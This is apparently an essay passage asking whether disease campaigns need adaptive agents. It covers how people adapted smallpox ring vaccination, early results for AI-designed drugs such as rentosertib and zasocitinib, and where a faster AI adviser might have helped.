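Mass vaccination deserves some of the credit along with containment. D. A. Henderson, who directed the WHO campaign, argued against dropping mass vaccination, and pointed out in an article for Healio (2013) that many countries had eliminated smallpox before the campaign began in 1967. A fixed plan worked in those countries, and the adaptive strategy mattered most where such a plan had failed.

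The rule, "find cases and vaccinate around them", is nearly as simple as a thermostat's. C. W. Dixon had used it in Libya in the 1940s and named it "ring vaccination". But somebody had to notice that the old plan was failing, work out why, persuade governments to change it, and keep the new plan going. In Zaire, work stopped whenever the government was late with its money, so the team set up a reserve bank account. In India, the head of the Tata Group, a large industrial company, helped persuade the prime minister to keep supporting the program. The people and institutions behind the rule were therefore a resourceful agent (step 4).

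Cohen says that the WHO came to see the field staff as problem-solvers and gave them room to experiment. Henderson contrasted this with the earlier malaria campaign, which used the same methods everywhere and failed. The comparison is weak evidence for flexibility, because malaria often causes no symptoms and the smallpox vaccine was much better than any tool against malaria.

The campaign also had some of the faults that Wentworth expects of goal-pursuers. Its score included vaccinations and cases but not consent. In Bangladesh, vaccinators sometimes chased people who ran away. "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors," one epidemiologist recalled.

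### What AI has added to drug discovery

The most advanced drug whose target and molecule both came from AI is probably rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to predict that a protein called TNIK was a good target and another to design molecules that block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate.

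*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial results in patients. In the trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air on average, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less. This is promising, but each group had only about 18 people. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a 52-week trial. It will enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

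Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by Takeda, is further along. In June 2026 it beat a rival drug in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists an expected decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in early 2027. But Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to credit AI with the discovery. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, and some earlier candidates had failed.

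In these projects, AI systems made predictions and proposed molecules, and people ran the trials. There is less evidence about systems that choose experiments and learn from the results. The best of the gene-selection systems in the CRISPR study did use feedback, but finding genes that affect a cell is far from developing a treatment.

The tracker also gives FDA estimates of how many drugs pass each phase of testing: about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2 and 25% to 30% in phase 3. At these rates, about 6% of the drugs that enter testing pass all three phases. If AI only produced candidates faster, companies would have more drugs to test, but most would still fail. A system that predicted which drugs would work in patients, and so doubled the success rate in phase 2, would double the overall rate. It could do this by answering questions, without running the trials.

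### Who does the adapting

Nearly every plan to fight a disease contains something that adapts, even when the treatment is fixed. A vaccine depends on the immune system, and a pill depends on a doctor who notices when it isn't working. The adaptive part doesn't have to be an AI or have goals beyond its task. The immune system and a trial's allocation formula have no such goals. A campaign does have wider goals, because it has to raise money and change people's minds, but in this case the agent was a group of people whom governments could question and replace.

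All the agents in these cases were human because until recently there were no others, so the cases can't show that an AI agent would have done worse. Smallpox has been eradicated, so no solution could have scored higher on that outcome. An AI agent could only have done the job sooner, more cheaply or with less coercion.

A stronger optimizer would probably have helped most in choosing a strategy. Dixon published his results in 1948, but the WHO's experts still assumed in 1964 that smallpox was highly contagious, and the strategy in West Africa changed only in 1968. An adviser that had put the evidence together ten years earlier might have spared millions of people the disease. A better predictor could also spare patients from trials of drugs that don't work. Cancer may offer larger gains, because tumors differ so much that there are far more combinations of drug and patient than any trial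 can cover. Even for cancer, Soares suspects that fast trial and error might be enough.

How fast the disease spreads also matters. Smallpox spread slowly enough for teams to find cases, talk to villagers and change their plans. Lane contrasts it with measles in West Africa, where one case often led to six or more and health workers struggled to trace who had infected whom. Vaccinating around each case would have been too slow, so most people had to be vaccinated before an outbreak began. People would have the most reason to hand decisions to a faster optimizer if a disease spread like measles and had no vaccine to give in advance.
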